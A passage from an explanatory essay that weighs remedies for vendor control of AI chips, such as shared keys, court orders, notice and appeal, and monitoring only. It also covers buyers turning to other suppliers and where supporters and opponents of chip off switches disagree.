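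Published rules would limit the key holder's discretion. For example, they might allow the key holder to refuse a licence only for a chip reported stolen or found in a forbidden country. Owners could then tell whether a refusal was legitimate. Such rules would work much better against smuggling than against seizures of power, which are hard to define in advance. A broad rule against "illegitimate" uses of AI would leave the key holder with almost as much discretion as before.

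A law could require a court order before anyone stopped a chip. This would substantially protect owners against the vendor, and against a president if the courts remained independent. It would protect foreign owners less, since the court would belong to the vendor's country. Judges can decide urgent cases quickly, but they need evidence, which a company seizing power would try to hide.

Notice and appeal would help owners correct mistakes, such as a licence refused because of the wrong serial number. But they would also give a guilty owner time to prepare. Suppose licences last 30 days, and the key holder must give 30 days' notice before refusing one. If the key holder decides to act just after a renewal, it will have to renew once more, and the chips will run for almost 60 more days. The key holder could instead stop the chips at once and hold a hearing within a few days, but an innocent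 cloud company could lose many of its customers in that time.

Limiting vendors to monitoring would avoid wrongful shutdowns. The designers of flexHEG argue that a system that only verified how people used chips would give states no new coercive power. That may be too optimistic, because a government that learned who was training a large model could send the police. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Owners may also refuse monitoring. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence.

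If chips had no kill switch, as Nvidia says they should not, vendors would lose their most dangerous power but keep the signing key, the licences and the spare parts. Vendors could give up more control by letting owners install their own keys, as many PCs already allow, and run whatever firmware they liked. This would protect owners from the vendor, but it would also make export controls harder to enforce and allow a careless owner to install malicious firmware.

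| Remedy | Would it restrain the vendor's home government? | Would it help if someone stole the key? | Could anyone still stop chips quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys | Yes, if no government can act alone | Yes, a thief would need several | Only if enough governments act together |
| Published rules | A little | No | Yes, in cases the rules foresee |
| Court order first | Yes, if courts are independent | No | In days at best |
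| Notice and appeal | A little | No | No |
| Monitoring only | Partly, though it could misuse the data | Partly, a thief might fake or read reports | No |
| No off switch | Yes | Partly, since a thief could still sign firmware | No |

Some combinations of remedies would work better than any single one. For example, a scheme could require a court order and several signatures, and apply only to very large training runs. Each addition would make wrongful shutdowns less likely, but would also give people who were seizing power more time.

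### Buyers who go elsewhere

Buyers who fear a cutoff can choose another supplier, which would weaken vendor control as a check on power. Those with the most reason to fear a cutoff would probably be among the first to leave, so the vendor would keep its power over the customers least likely to need restraining.

China's shift to its own chips is the main example of buyers leaving a vendor. Analysts expect domestic vendors to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Fear of a kill switch can explain only part of this shift, because American export bans and Chinese industrial policy also push buyers toward domestic chips. Elsewhere, companies have kept buying from Nvidia despite its new monitoring requirement, which suggests that the cost of changing vendors still outweighs their concern.

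More suppliers would weaken the argument that vendor control concentrates power, since no single company could stop most of the world's AI. But a buyer who moved from Nvidia to Huawei would still depend on a vendor with a powerful government behind it. Competition would protect buyers better if some vendors had no way to disable chips after selling them, or if owners could use several brands without rewriting their software.

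Supporters could seek a treaty requiring the same switch in every vendor's chips, so that buyers could not avoid it by changing vendors. This would restore the check, but it would also create the worldwide power that opponents fear most.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that few companies design AI chips, that someone could abuse an off switch, and that vendors should refuse to supply smugglers. They disagree mainly on narrower questions.

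One open question is whether a vendor would defy its own government. Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone suggests that a large American company sometimes will. The reinstatement of Huang suggests that Nvidia would find it difficult, though that decision was about an executive and not a chip. A better test would be a government order that Nvidia considered unlawful. If Nvidia challenged the order in court and won, the case that vendor control checks government power would be stronger.

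The sides also disagree about whether rules can limit the power to its original purpose. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software in December 2025 and within a year had made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Opponents can reasonably expect the use of an off switch for smuggled chips to expand in the same way. A working system with shared keys would be evidence that rules can limit the power, particularly if it had blocked a request from one of its own members, but nobody has built one.

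They also differ in how they compare the danger of unchecked AI with that of a misused switch. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will try to seize power with AI in a given decade, and a 20% chance that a switch would stop them. The switch would then have a 0.4% chance of preventing a seizure of power that decade. If it raised the chance of an equally bad abuse by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. Attempts to misuse AI systems, and tests of what those systems can do, could change estimates of the danger of unchecked AI, while the record of governments and companies with other forms of remote control could change estimates of the danger of a misused switch.

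Finally, they disagree about whether less drastic checks would be enough. If cloud companies, courts and utilities can already stop a dangerous AI project, a switch in the chip adds risk for little benefit. A government and a cloud company could test this by running exercises to measure how long they take to shut down a large training run whose operators resist, including at a site with its own guards and generators. If they could do it within hours, there would be much less reason to build a switch into every chip.
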